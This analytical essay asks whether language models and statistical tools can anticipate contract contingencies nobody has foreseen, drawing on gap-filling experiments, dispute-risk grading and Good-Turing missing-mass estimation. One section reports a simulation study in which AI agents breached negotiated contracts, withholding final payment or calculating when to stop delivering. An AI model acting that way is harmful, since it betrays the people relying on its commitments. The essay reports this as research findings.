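Every clause hidden in these experiments came from an existing contract, so a drafter had already foreseen the contingency and written a term for it. The method cannot produce a contingency that nobody foresaw, because there would be no clause to hide.

The questions also told readers what had happened, for example that a performer had been injured or a client had settled. Readers only had to predict what the parties had agreed should follow. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effort of working out consequences, not the effort of thinking of contingencies. The dairy's lawyer has to think of the unwanted bottles before she can ask a model who should pay for them.

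Other parts of a contract can also hint at a clause that existed. Another section of the rapper's agreement stated that a cancellation "does not affect the right of Agency to Commission". If the parties had never thought about cancellation, the contract would not have contained that sentence to help the models.

The main limitation, which Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge, is that their "gaps were manufactured, not (as in nature) exposed by contingent events." They think the experiment most closely resembles cases where the parties agreed on a term but failed to write it down, and approximates cases where the parties would predictably have agreed had they considered the matter. They guess that these two situations account for most live disputes. The experiment provides little evidence about gaps that the parties left because they disagreed or did not want a court to fill them.

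They answer that drafters work within familiar types of deal, allocate risk consistently across clauses, and adjust the price to match, so it would be surprising if the unwritten parts of a deal followed a completely different pattern. They are unsure whether real gaps are harder to fill than hidden clauses. Parties tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make hidden clauses harder. But real gaps could be harder, because models have been trained on many written terms and the gaps that reach court may more often involve events that nobody foresaw.

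This answer is convincing for many oversights. If the bottle agreement makes the manufacturer bear the risks of fire and storm, we can reasonably infer that the parties would have treated a flood the same way. But the pattern of risks in a contract only helps with an event once somebody has described it. The dairy could use the pattern to work out who should bear the cost if shops refused the bottles, but not to foresee that shops might refuse them.

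Arbel and Hoffman expect prediction tools to have a large effect on drafting. They suggest that parties could name a particular model in the contract, and a court would consider its predictions when filling gaps. Both sides would then have a reason to run the draft through that model before signing, and might also ask it to generate contingencies. They would see how the model would fill each gap, so they would leave fewer gaps by accident and contracts would become more complete, "perhaps precipitously". This is plausible for familiar contingencies, but Arbel and Hoffman did not ask models to generate contingencies in their experiments, so the results do not show how many a model would find.

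### Predicting disputes from the wording

The Free Systems study is closer to a drafter's position, because its software had to assess a rule without being told which event would cause trouble. It used 10,000 rules from Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people bet on future events. Each bet has a written rule that determines who wins, and traders sometimes dispute the result. The main analysis used Polymarket, which has public records of these disputes.

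The researchers drew up a rubric of ten common flaws with help from the language model Claude. One is failing to name a source that will settle the question. Another is failing to identify a person or organisation precisely enough, as happened with the ship called Peerless. The language model GPT-4.1 scored every rule from 0 to 3 on each flaw, where 3 meant severe ambiguity. A second program then learned from past disputes which combinations of scores tended to lead to trouble.

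Given one rule that had led to a dispute and one that had not, the program ranked the disputed rule as riskier about three times out of four, compared with half the time for a coin toss. The researchers also turned the predicted risks into grades, and contracts graded CCC were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A. The grades help in deciding which drafts deserve another look, but they don't list the actual problems. If two in a hundred A-grade rules led to a dispute, about seven in a hundred CCC rules would, and the other 93 would not.

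The strongest warning signs were a vague central question, uncertainty about which entity counted, and a missing source for the result. Free Systems points out that the causation may run the other way, since events that are hard to judge may also be hard to write rules for. If so, better wording would prevent fewer disputes than the correlation suggests.

GPT-4.1's training data may also have included some of the disputes, which could have led it to mark those rules down. The success rate of three in four may therefore be too high. The researchers plan to test the method on bets that have not yet been settled.

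While building the grader, the researchers met a problem that closely resembles the sceptical worry. An early version of its instructions listed institutions that might settle a bet, including the US Federal Reserve, FIFA and the Grammys. The model relied too heavily on these examples and missed similar institutions in other fields. This shows how a list of known cases can narrow the range of cases a tool identifies. But the researchers fixed the problem by replacing the list with a more general explanation, without retraining the model, so the model's training was not the whole cause.

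Drafters can use the rubric to find unclear wording about an event they already had in mind, but someone looking for loopholes could use it just as easily. It was not designed to find events that the rule doesn't cover. Free Systems concedes that even perfectly worded contracts "won't anticipate major future shifts".

These studies suggest that several parts of the work on a familiar contract have become cheaper. The dairy's lawyer can ask a model what bottle contracts usually provide, how a proposed term fits the rest of her draft, and which phrases are likely to cause a dispute. Some of the searching that the two firms sensibly skipped when it was charged at a lawyer's daily rate may now be worth paying for. The lawyer still has to watch for answers that reflect the usual deal instead of her client's, especially where her client wants something unusual.

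### Clauses that the agents left out

Making it easier to search for contingencies helps only if somebody does the search. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when they draft their own contracts. In their simulation, ContractSim, one model plays a caterer and another a customer who wants regular deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They negotiate a contract in ordinary language and then perform it over eleven weeks that alternate between payment and production.

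In the most uncertain settings, the caterer pays either $1 or $3 for mozzarella with equal probability, may receive as little as half of an ingredient order, and may lose up to two units of each ingredient to spoilage. The caterer knows these odds before it negotiates, and neither side can renegotiate later. The contract could therefore allow for a bad week by letting the caterer make up a shortfall later or substitute dishes of equal value, or by reducing the next payment.

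The study paired Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol in every combination, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in agreement. The contracts were fairly efficient when there was no randomness, but in one of the most uncertain settings only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides. A simple program that began with high demands and lowered them as the deadline approached did better. Sajja and colleagues attribute part of the difference to missing contingency clauses, which could have raised the two sides' payoffs without making the contract harder to fulfil. The models included such clauses only when the researchers prompted them to.

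The caterer already knew about the hazards, so this was not a failure to imagine them. The caterer was like a lawyer who knows that resin prices move and still signs the standard form. Prompting helped only partly, because the clauses the models then wrote did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil. The clauses may have been poor, or there may have been little room for improvement, since the contracts already scored 93.8 per cent on the study's measure of completeness. The simulation is therefore better evidence that models can fail to use their foresight than that this failure makes a large practical difference.

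Sajja and colleagues also tested how the models behaved once a contract was in force. They used 180 ready-made contracts and paired the models with programs that complied for as long as the models did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, and typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the food. Easier contracts and additional contingency clauses did not reduce these breaches. Telling the models not to breach, or that the same parties would deal with each other again, lowered the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but often reduced profit substantially.

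Some of the breaches involved careful forward planning. In one game, Claude Opus 5 played a caterer that kept delivering until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped because it had calculated that losing those payments would be cheaper than continuing. The models were told to maximize their own payoffs and could look several weeks ahead to do so, but they did not use this foresight when negotiating contracts to include protection against bad weeks.

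## Estimating how much has never been seen

A record of past cases has no entry for a kind of case that has never come up, so, as *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, "unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent types". But statisticians have known since the 1940s how to use the same record to estimate how common the unseen kinds are when taken together. Past cases can therefore tell us something about novel ones, which qualifies the third sentence of the sceptical argument.

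Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 old supply agreements ended in a dispute, and a clerk sorts the disputes by cause. Eight causes, such as late delivery and unpaid invoices, come up about a hundred times each. Another 110 causes are much rarer.

| Times a cause occurs | Number of causes | Disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 102 | 4 | 408 |
| 103 | 4 | 412 |
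| Total | 118 | 1,000 |

The insurer wants to know how likely it is that the next dispute will have a cause that is not in its files. This probability is called the missing mass. If p(x) is the probability that a dispute has cause x, the missing mass is the sum of p(x) over every cause x that is not in the files. The insurer cannot calculate this sum because it knows neither the missing causes nor their probabilities. It cannot use the frequencies in its files instead, because they already add up to 1 and so give new causes a probability of zero.

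### Kinds that occur once

The usual estimate, which statisticians call the Good–Turing estimate, is the number of kinds that occur exactly once divided by the number of cases. In the example it is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) recounts that, according to Good, Alan Turing had developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

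The method works because removing one dispute from the files imitates the insurer's real position, with a set of old disputes and one more to come. If none of the other 999 disputes has the same cause, the removed one would have been new to an insurer that had seen only those 999. If we remove each of the 1,000 disputes in turn, putting it back before removing the next, only the 60 one-off disputes would have been new. So 6 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often the next dispute will be new.

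A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n cases with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is also the chance that the kind is absent from the first n − 1 cases and appears in the nth. Summing over all kinds shows that, on average, the estimate from n cases equals the missing mass after n − 1 cases. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, use the same leave-one-out reasoning to show that the estimate is accurate for any large sample, whatever the probabilities of the different kinds.

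*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives a formula for the typical error, which is about 1.1 percentage points in the example. With 1,000 cases and the least favourable set of probabilities, the typical error would be about 2.5 points. The paper also proves that no other method could reduce this worst-case error below about 1.6 points.

The counts of kinds that have occurred contain nearly all the relevant information. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, wrote the expected missing mass as a series whose first term is the Good–Turing estimate. In the insurer's case, the second term lowers the estimate by only 0.006 of a percentage point. The unknown probabilities appear separately only in a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the record grows. Most of the error therefore comes from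 chance in which kinds occurred, and a better formula helps only moderately. Lee and Böhme used a program to search for better formulas, and those it found had roughly 80 per cent of the Good–Turing estimate's mean squared error.

An error bound that holds for every possible set of probabilities is much wider than these typical errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one by the computer scientists David McAllester and Luis Ortiz. With 1,000 disputes, the missing mass is within 16 percentage points of the estimate, at 95 per cent confidence. The insurer would need about 260,000 disputes to reduce that margin to one point.

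### New kinds in the next thousand disputes

If 6 per cent of the next 1,000 disputes had new causes, the insurer should expect fewer than 60 new causes, because some of those 60 disputes will share one. In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin published a formula for the number of new kinds to expect. It starts with the number of kinds that occur once, subtracts the number that occur twice, adds the number that occur three times, and continues with alternating signs. The prediction for the insurer is 60 − 30 + 20 − 4 + 4 = 50 new causes.

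The alternating signs come from a series expansion. Suppose a cause produces λ disputes per thousand on average. The chance that it is absent from the files and then appears in the next 1,000 disputes is close to e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the second factor gives e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Apart from their signs, the terms of this series are the chances that the cause occurs exactly once, twice, three times and so on. Summing the series over all causes gives the expected number of causes that occur once, minus the expected number that occur twice, plus the expected number that occur three times, and so on.

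The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would see in another two years (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016, *Estimating the number of unseen species*). Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and his table continued up to species caught 15 times. Good and Toulmin's formula, which improved on Fisher's answer, predicts 75 new species.

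For a long time nobody had a well-founded way to calculate a margin of error for such a prediction. Eriksson (2026) provides one for large samples in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*. When the second sample is as big as the first, the variance of the error is roughly the number of kinds seen so far plus the predicted number of new ones. For the insurer that is 118 + 50 = 168, which gives a standard error of about 13 and a 95 per cent interval of about 25 to 75 new causes. The range is wide, but even its low end would mean that the insurer's list of causes is far from complete.

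### Looking further ahead

The Good–Toulmin formula can also predict the number of new kinds in a further sample t times as large as the record. To do this, it multiplies the number of kinds that occur i times in the record by tⁱ. This does no harm when t is below 1, but for t = 2 the formula predicts about 2 × 10³¹ new causes among the insurer's next 2,000 disputes. Almost all of that total comes from the eight most common causes, which each led to 102 or 103 disputes and are therefore multiplied by 2¹⁰² or 2¹⁰³. Whether late delivery led to 102 disputes or 103 is pure chance and has no bearing on the number of unseen causes.

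Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the formula by cutting the series off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They proved that the result is reliable for t up to about the logarithm of n, the number of cases in the record. Leaving aside a constant factor, their upper limit on the squared error is n^(−1/t), measured as a fraction of the square of nt, the largest number of new kinds that could appear. With 1,000 cases, n^(−1/t) is about 0.03 for t = 2 and 0.37 for t = 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Ignoring the record and always guessing half the maximum would give an error of at most 0.25 on the same measure.

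They also proved that no method can extend the range by more than a constant factor unless it assumes something about the probabilities. Collecting more cases helps slowly, because the range grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. An insurer with a million disputes on record could look only twice as far ahead, in proportion to its record, as one with a thousand. The methods are therefore suited to questions about the next year or two of business, but much less suited to estimating how many kinds of dispute could ever arise.

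### Very small probabilities

An error of one percentage point is tolerable when the missing mass is 6 per cent. But if the true figure is one in 10,000 and a new kind of dispute could bankrupt the dairy, an estimate of zero would be useless, even though it would be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The dairy then needs relative accuracy, meaning an estimate within, say, 10 per cent of the true value.

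Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no method can guarantee this for every population, even as the number of cases grows without limit.

1. Start with a population in which the first kind has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Split every kind after the first into two, with a quarter of the probability in one and three-quarters in the other, and number the two in either order.
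2. Take two such populations that have the opposite order at one step, and draw the same number of cases from each. If that number suits the step, there is a small but fixed chance that the samples are identical and contain everything up to the first of the two kinds at that step, and nothing after it.
3. The second kind is still missing. It is the larger of the two in one population and the smaller in the other, so the missing masses are in the ratio 7 to 5.
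4. Any method must give the same answer for identical samples. For at least one of the populations, that answer is wrong by a sixth or more.
5. By choosing the unfavourable order at every step, Mossel and Ohannessian build, for any given method, a single population on which it keeps failing at larger and larger sample sizes.

This result is weaker than it may sound. They establish only a two in 10,000 chance of identical samples, and they made no serious effort to find the best figure. The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but a particular estimate may still be good.

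The Good–Turing estimate is unreliable, however, for populations whose probabilities fall this fast. When each kind is half as probable as the one before, on average only one or two kinds occur exactly once, no matter how many cases are recorded, so chance always has a large effect on the estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2014) gives conditions under which the estimate's relative error vanishes. The main condition is that the expected number of kinds seen exactly once keeps growing as the record grows.

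### What a power law adds

Power laws meet that condition. In a power law, the probability of the j-th most common kind is proportional to j^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1. If α is 1/2, the tenth most common kind is a hundredth as common as the first. Rare kinds are so numerous that, however many cases are collected, some kinds will have been seen only once. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) showed in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* that, for power laws, the relative error of the Good–Turing estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2), where n is the number of cases, and that no method can achieve a faster rate for all of them. If α is 1/2, halving the relative error takes 16 times as many cases.

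A power law also allows predictions well beyond the logarithmic limit. Eriksson estimates α by dividing the number of one-off kinds by the number of kinds seen, which for the insurer gives 60/118, or about 0.51. If K is the number of kinds seen so far, the predicted number of new ones is K × ((1 + t)^α − 1). This gives about 50 new kinds in the next 1,000 disputes, the same as before, and about 260 in the next 9,000. If the power law holds, Eriksson's formula gives a margin of error of roughly 95 either way.

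The causes in the insurer's files probably don't follow a power law. Under a power law with this α, about 15 causes should have occurred twice and 7 three times, but the actual numbers are 30 and 20. A curve that fitted these counts better would fall faster and predict fewer than 260 new causes. The agreement at 50 doesn't support the longer forecast, because quite different curves can agree over the next 1,000 disputes and diverge afterwards.

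Eriksson's own tests are also a reason for caution. They covered the words of *Hamlet*, butterfly records, social network messages, genome fragments and packs of trading cards. Neither the power-law methods nor the others were consistently better across these data sets, and the power-law methods did not dominate even at long range, where theory favours them.

### A size without a list

These formulas use only how often each kind occurs, not what it is. Ayed and colleagues describe the actual values of the observations as irrelevant to the problem. If the clerk replaced "late delivery" and "unpaid invoice" with code numbers, the estimate would still be 6 per cent.

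For the same reason, nobody can work backwards from the calculation to identify the missing kinds. Suppose two causes that have never occurred, such as a strike by mould-makers and a ban on a dye, swapped probabilities. The insurer's files would be exactly as probable as before, so the counts cannot show which cause is more likely. They do show that each unseen cause is probably rare, since a cause with a probability of half a per cent would have less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of being absent from 1,000 disputes. The 6 per cent must therefore be spread over many causes, and the dairy's lawyer cannot write a clause for any of them until she has thought of it in some other way.

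The estimate is still useful for decisions that do not depend on knowing what the new cause will be. If about one dispute in seventeen will have a new cause, the insurer can set money aside, and the dairy can judge how much a right to renegotiate is worth. Both would also need some idea of the cost from another source, because the counts do not include it and a new kind of dispute might cost a thousand dollars or close the plant.

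The 6 per cent is also a rough upper limit on how often a prediction tool built from these files would be used on a genuinely novel contingency, because some of the kinds absent from the record may still be predictable from its patterns.

Software testers use the estimate in the same way. Böhme treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each test input as a specimen. An unseen error would be a new species, so the chance of finding one cannot exceed the chance of finding any new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* concludes that if a long series of random tests has exposed no error, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. If 20 behaviours have each occurred exactly once in a million tests, that bound is about 20 in a million. The testers then know roughly how much risk remains, but not where any remaining bug is.

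*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the idea to testing AI systems before release. Ordinary Good–Turing margins assume that the number of tests was fixed in advance, but testers often stop when the results look good enough. The paper develops a bound on the missing mass that holds whenever they stop. Like the other methods, it gives an upper limit on the total probability of unseen failures without describing any of them.

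### Independent cases and agreed kinds

The simple versions of these methods assume that cases are independent draws from one fixed process. If the process changes after the record ends, or if an opponent picks the next case, the 6 per cent estimate may not apply. Even if the process stays the same, the estimate can be wrong if cases come in clusters.

Suppose the insurer's 1,000 disputes had instead come from 50 faulty products, each failing in its own way and leading to 20 disputes in a row. No cause would then occur exactly once, so the estimate would be zero, even though the next faulty product would very probably fail in a new way. If the insurer counted products instead of disputes, all 50 causes would occur once and the estimate would be 100 per cent. *Just Wing It* (2024) analyses a "sticky" process like this, in which each case tends to repeat the one before. In such a process with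 many equally common kinds, the Good–Turing estimate is too low by an amount that does not disappear as the record grows.

Changing the unit of observation sometimes solves the problem. Eriksson treats all the butterflies caught in one day as a single observation, because days are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies. But this doesn't work for every data set. With the social network messages, methods that predicted well when Eriksson shuffled the messages did not predict well when the messages were in their original order. Eriksson suggests testing how well a method predicts the later part of a record from the early part, which the insurer could do with its own files.

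The other assumption is that everyone agrees on how to sort cases into kinds. If the clerk used only the headings "delivery", "payment" and "quality", every heading would have hundreds of disputes and the estimate would be zero. If she recorded every detail, no two disputes would be alike and the estimate would be 100 per cent. Between these extremes, finer sorting can multiply the answer. In Eriksson's example of a collection of paired shoes, someone who counts left and right shoes as different kinds should predict twice as many new kinds as someone who counts pairs. The figure of 6 per cent therefore depends on the clerk's headings as well as on the disputes. A sensible rule for somebody drafting a contract is to put two disputes under separate headings if they call for different terms.

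The clerk must also recognize a new kind of cause when it arrives. If her form, like the software in the self-driving contract, records the shops' refusal of the bottles only as a fall in orders, she will file it as one more ordinary dispute. The number of causes seen only once then does not rise, so the estimate of the missing mass comes out too low. This error is most likely when the new kind involves a concept the clerk lacks.

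## Whether a model can list what its record does not contain

The insurer can estimate from its files that about 6 per cent of future disputes will have new causes, but it can't tell from them what those causes will be. A language model can at least suggest some. If the dairy's lawyer asks for a thousand things that could go wrong with the bottle agreement, the model will write a thousand, and some of them may be sentences that nobody has written before. A sceptic therefore needs more than the fact that prediction tools learn from the past to show that they don't help with genuinely novel contingencies. The fuller argument has four premises and a conclusion.

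1. A tool's list depends on its record, its vocabulary and its way of ranking possibilities.
2. A contingency helps a drafter only if the tool ranks it above countless irrelevant ones.
3. The ranking rests on frequencies, similarities or causal relations that the tool learned from its record.
4. A genuinely novel contingency matters through a relation that the record does not show.
5. So there is no reason to expect it in a list short enough to use.

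Few people would dispute (1). The ranking can be implicit. A language model composes its answer from likely words, so the possibilities it mentions first, or in most of its attempts, are in effect the ones it ranks highest. The conclusion is fairly cautious, because it does not rule out a novel contingency getting onto the list by luck.

### Thirty features and a thirty-first

Suppose the lawyer describes the future of the agreement with thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether the resin price doubles, whether the plant floods and whether the dairy loses its largest customer. These features have 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Reading one per second without stopping would take her 34 years, and the agreement lasts three. If none of the features is about shops refusing the bottles, none of the combinations includes that event. She could add it as a thirty-first feature, which would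 double the list, but only if she had already thought of it.

Most of these combinations are not worth reading, since few disputes depend on thirty things at once. Only 4,525 combinations involve one, two or three of the features, and she could read those in 75 minutes. But thirty features is very few. With a thousand, there are about 166 million ways to choose three, and reading them all would take her more than five years.

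A computer can run through a billion combinations quickly, but choosing among them is harder. Suppose 100 of the 1.07 billion deserve a clause, and a program flags all 100 but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The lawyer then receives about 107,000 false alarms along with the 100 useful warnings. For half the warnings to be useful, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one in eleven million of the others.

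Engineers already face a small version of this problem in hazard and operability studies, where they go through a chemical plant asking what would happen if a flow, temperature or pressure departed from its intended value. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes software that writes about 200 rows of such a study in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin expect engineers to spend their time reviewing the drafts instead of writing them. If an engineer took three minutes over each row, the review would take about ten hours.

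### What the arguments about induction prove

Premise (3) raises the old question of how far past cases can guide anyone about cases outside them. Three famous arguments bear on this question, and people often overstate what each one shows.

In 1739 David Hume argued that nothing can prove that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove it because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument from experience already assumes the resemblance. He questioned whether predictions can be justified but did not claim that they fail. His argument applies equally to next month's bottle delivery and a new kind of dispute, so it can't explain why a tool would predict the first well and the second badly.

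Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from the 1950s, is about which patterns to extend. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two imply different colours for emeralds not examined by that date. Observations alone therefore do not settle what to expect, and a learner has to favour some categories over others. Goodman thought that people favour the words they have long used in predictions. A model trained on human writing probably has similar preferences, which help in familiar cases but may make it less likely to list a contingency that needs a new category. The puzzle does not show that there is any particular category the model cannot form.

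The no-free-lunch theorems are proven, but their results are averages over every possible world. Suppose three yes-or-no features divide supply agreements into eight types, and the insurer's record shows whether each of five types leads to disputes. The other three types could turn out in 2³ = 8 ways. If all eight are equally likely, any method of prediction gets an average of 1.5 of the three types right, the same as tossing a coin. In 1996 David Wolpert proved the general version, that every learning method has the same expected error on cases outside its record when averaged over all possible relations between features and outcomes. A year later he and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search methods that never try the same option twice. None of them finds good options sooner than any other when averaged over all possible ways of scoring the options.

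The theorems show that when a method beats guessing on unseen cases, it does so because its assumptions suit the world. They do not show that learning fails, since nothing suggests that the real world is a random draw from all possible relations. Premise (3) is too narrow in one way, because designers can supply some of a method's assumptions, such as the laws of physics.

### Recombining known elements

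Premise (4) looks doubtful when every element of a contingency is familiar. Someone who knows about bowls of water, mosquitoes and yellow fever could in principle connect them, and so could a model.

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that if a discovery links an old object to an old attribute, his search through the blank cells of the old table will eventually reach a clue to it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a link already marked with a cross in the table would not be new. The guarantee becomes less useful as the table grows. A table of 300 objects and 300 attributes with crosses in a tenth of its cells has 81,000 blanks, and the theorem does not rank them. Sinclair-Desgagné suggests weighting the attributes, but the weights would have to come from what people already know.

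A language model can supply a ranking that the bare table lacks, because it has learned which connections are plausible. In 1881, the year the French began work on the Panama Canal, the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. A model trained on the medical journals of the day might have connected his theory with the bowls of water under the hospital beds. But most doctors blamed filth or bad air, so a ranking learned from those journals would probably have put mosquitoes well down the list, and the hospital's staff would have seen the warning only if they read that far.

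Some software avoids ranking by covering every combination of a fixed set of elements. Participants in a scenario-planning workshop often combine the two factors they consider most uncertain into four stories about the future. *Polyscene* (2026) describes a program that explores all the sequences its budget allows and writes one scenario for each combination of events it can reach. This covers much more than four stories do, but the program combines only events that belong to the topic it is given.

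*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar tool for a method that looks for accidents in which every part of a system works as designed but the parts give each other unsafe instructions. A language model first lists the system's controllers and the actions each can take. The tool then opens four slots for every action, one for each way an action can be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Because the tool opens slots only for listed actions, it does not examine any action the model left out. With models from five vendors, the tool found between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. Some of this spread may come from differences between the systems, but the number also depends on how many controllers and actions the model listed at the start.

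A model can also be given every element of a danger and still rank the combination too low to mention. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models readings from safety sensors in 60 scenarios. The models were almost always right when a single reading exceeded its limit, scoring between 0.975 and 1. When several readings were high but all below their limits, the models gave no precautionary warning. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested, which included ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and better instructions might have helped.

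### Causal models and simulation

A causal model can do more than combine familiar elements, because it can calculate what would follow from an event that has never happened. If resin accounts for four of the ten cents that a bottle costs, the dairy can work out that a tenfold rise in the resin price would bring the cost to 46 cents, even if the price has never risen that far. Engineers can also simulate a bridge in a stronger earthquake than any on record. Both calculations rely on a relation that was learned from ordinary observations and still holds in extreme conditions.

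The calculation covers only the variables in the model, and no amount of data can prove that the list of variables is complete. Innes and colleagues point out that a model that fits the evidence will still fit after one adds another variable. Their software agent therefore keeps its model as simple as the evidence allows. This is sensible, since it could otherwise keep adding variables forever, but it also means the barley farmer's model contains no fungus until the deformed crop or the neighbour's advice gives a reason to add one.

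Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe the same difficulty with cars that brake automatically. These cars operate in an "open context", an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to say what the car should do in every condition. The designers can simulate millions of encounters with cars and cyclists, but they still have to decide what else to include in the simulation.

A tool can sometimes detect that its model is missing something. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, define novelty relative to a set of hypotheses and work out how a predictor can recognize that its observations rule out the whole set. The dairy could use such a warning to call for a renegotiation early, but not to draft the agreement, because the warning depends on observations that do not exist at that stage.

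These examples show that premise (4) is ambiguous. It might mean that no text or case in the record states the relevant relation. The premise is then true of a great many contingencies, but the conclusion does not follow, because a model may infer the relation from others it has learned. The premise might instead mean that nothing the model has learned would lead it to the relation. The argument is then much stronger, but it covers only contingencies that are novel in the strict sense.

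### A broader record than any drafter's

Genuinely novel contingencies may be rarer than contingencies that surprise the parties. Scientists and journalists have written for decades about hormone-like compounds in plastics, so a language model might well mention them if the dairy's lawyer asked about health scares, even though the idea was new to both firms. A broad record reduces the number of cases to which premise (4) applies, but it does not refute the premise.

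In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 how six consumer products, including window blinds, hammers and bath toys, might fail and what to do about it. Product safety professionals judged the answers. ChatGPT did better at brainstorming failures and remedies than at other parts of the work, where the professionals found errors and advice that was too generic or occasionally "outlandish". The model is old now, but a more lasting limitation is that Collier and colleagues deliberately chose products with known hazards, so the experiment could show whether ChatGPT recalled familiar dangers but not whether it could find new ones.

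In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on describing and ranking hazards. They assembled 3,000 cases from the car industry, all about vehicles that apply drive force when they should not. Nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received details of the road, weather, traffic and speeds. The models had to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk, and judge how likely, severe and controllable the danger was. Another language model scored the descriptions by comparing them with those of certified safety engineers. In a sample of 180 answers, its scores agreed closely with those of human experts.

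With three worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but the highest score for explaining how the situation led to the hazardous event was 0.2. Wu and colleagues trace many of the errors to missing details of the scenario. The models were also poor at assigning cases to risk classes, with a best score of 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare classes count as much as common ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models more often made the dangerous mistake of putting hazards that the engineers considered serious enough for special safety requirements into the class without any. The rate rose from 14.9 to 41 per cent.

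This is fairly direct evidence that ranking is harder for these models than naming what could go wrong. But the hazards were familiar, and Wu and colleagues supplied the scenario each time. A model that described a real danger the engineers had missed would also have lost points for departing from their answer.

Two other tests found the models unreliable. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* tested current models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios, and concluded that they fall far short of what safe laboratory work requires. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out risk assessments on their own and found weaknesses in both, though ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive.

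### Similar lists from different models

A lawyer who distrusts one model's ranking can consult several models. This helps less if they all rank possibilities in much the same way, as the six models that made the same mistakes about hidden clauses seemed to do.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most of the answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

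In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures exaggerate how similar the answers are. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format, so their similarity is typically 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also gave the request about time to 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers contained a river.

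They then asked for something unexpected, or told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, and the answers became more varied by the numerical measures. Among answers with a classifiable idea, the share with the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the most effective wordings. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain that change.

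Asking for several answers at once may work better. In the experiment on time, 132 of the 750 answers gave more than one metaphor, and 26 of the 37 different metaphors appeared only in those answers. This suggests that the lawyer should ask for a long list of dangers instead of the greatest one, though she would then have more to read. Metaphors are only a rough guide to commercial risks, because models may agree more or less about those risks than they do about time.

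### The same limit in people

Human drafters also rank possibilities by what they have learned, so if the four premises count against a language model, they also count against the dairy's lawyer, whose record is far smaller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends expert judgement for new AI systems partly because numerical methods can fail where there is no historical precedent. But experts also formed their judgement on earlier cases, so a lack of precedent makes the task harder for them too.

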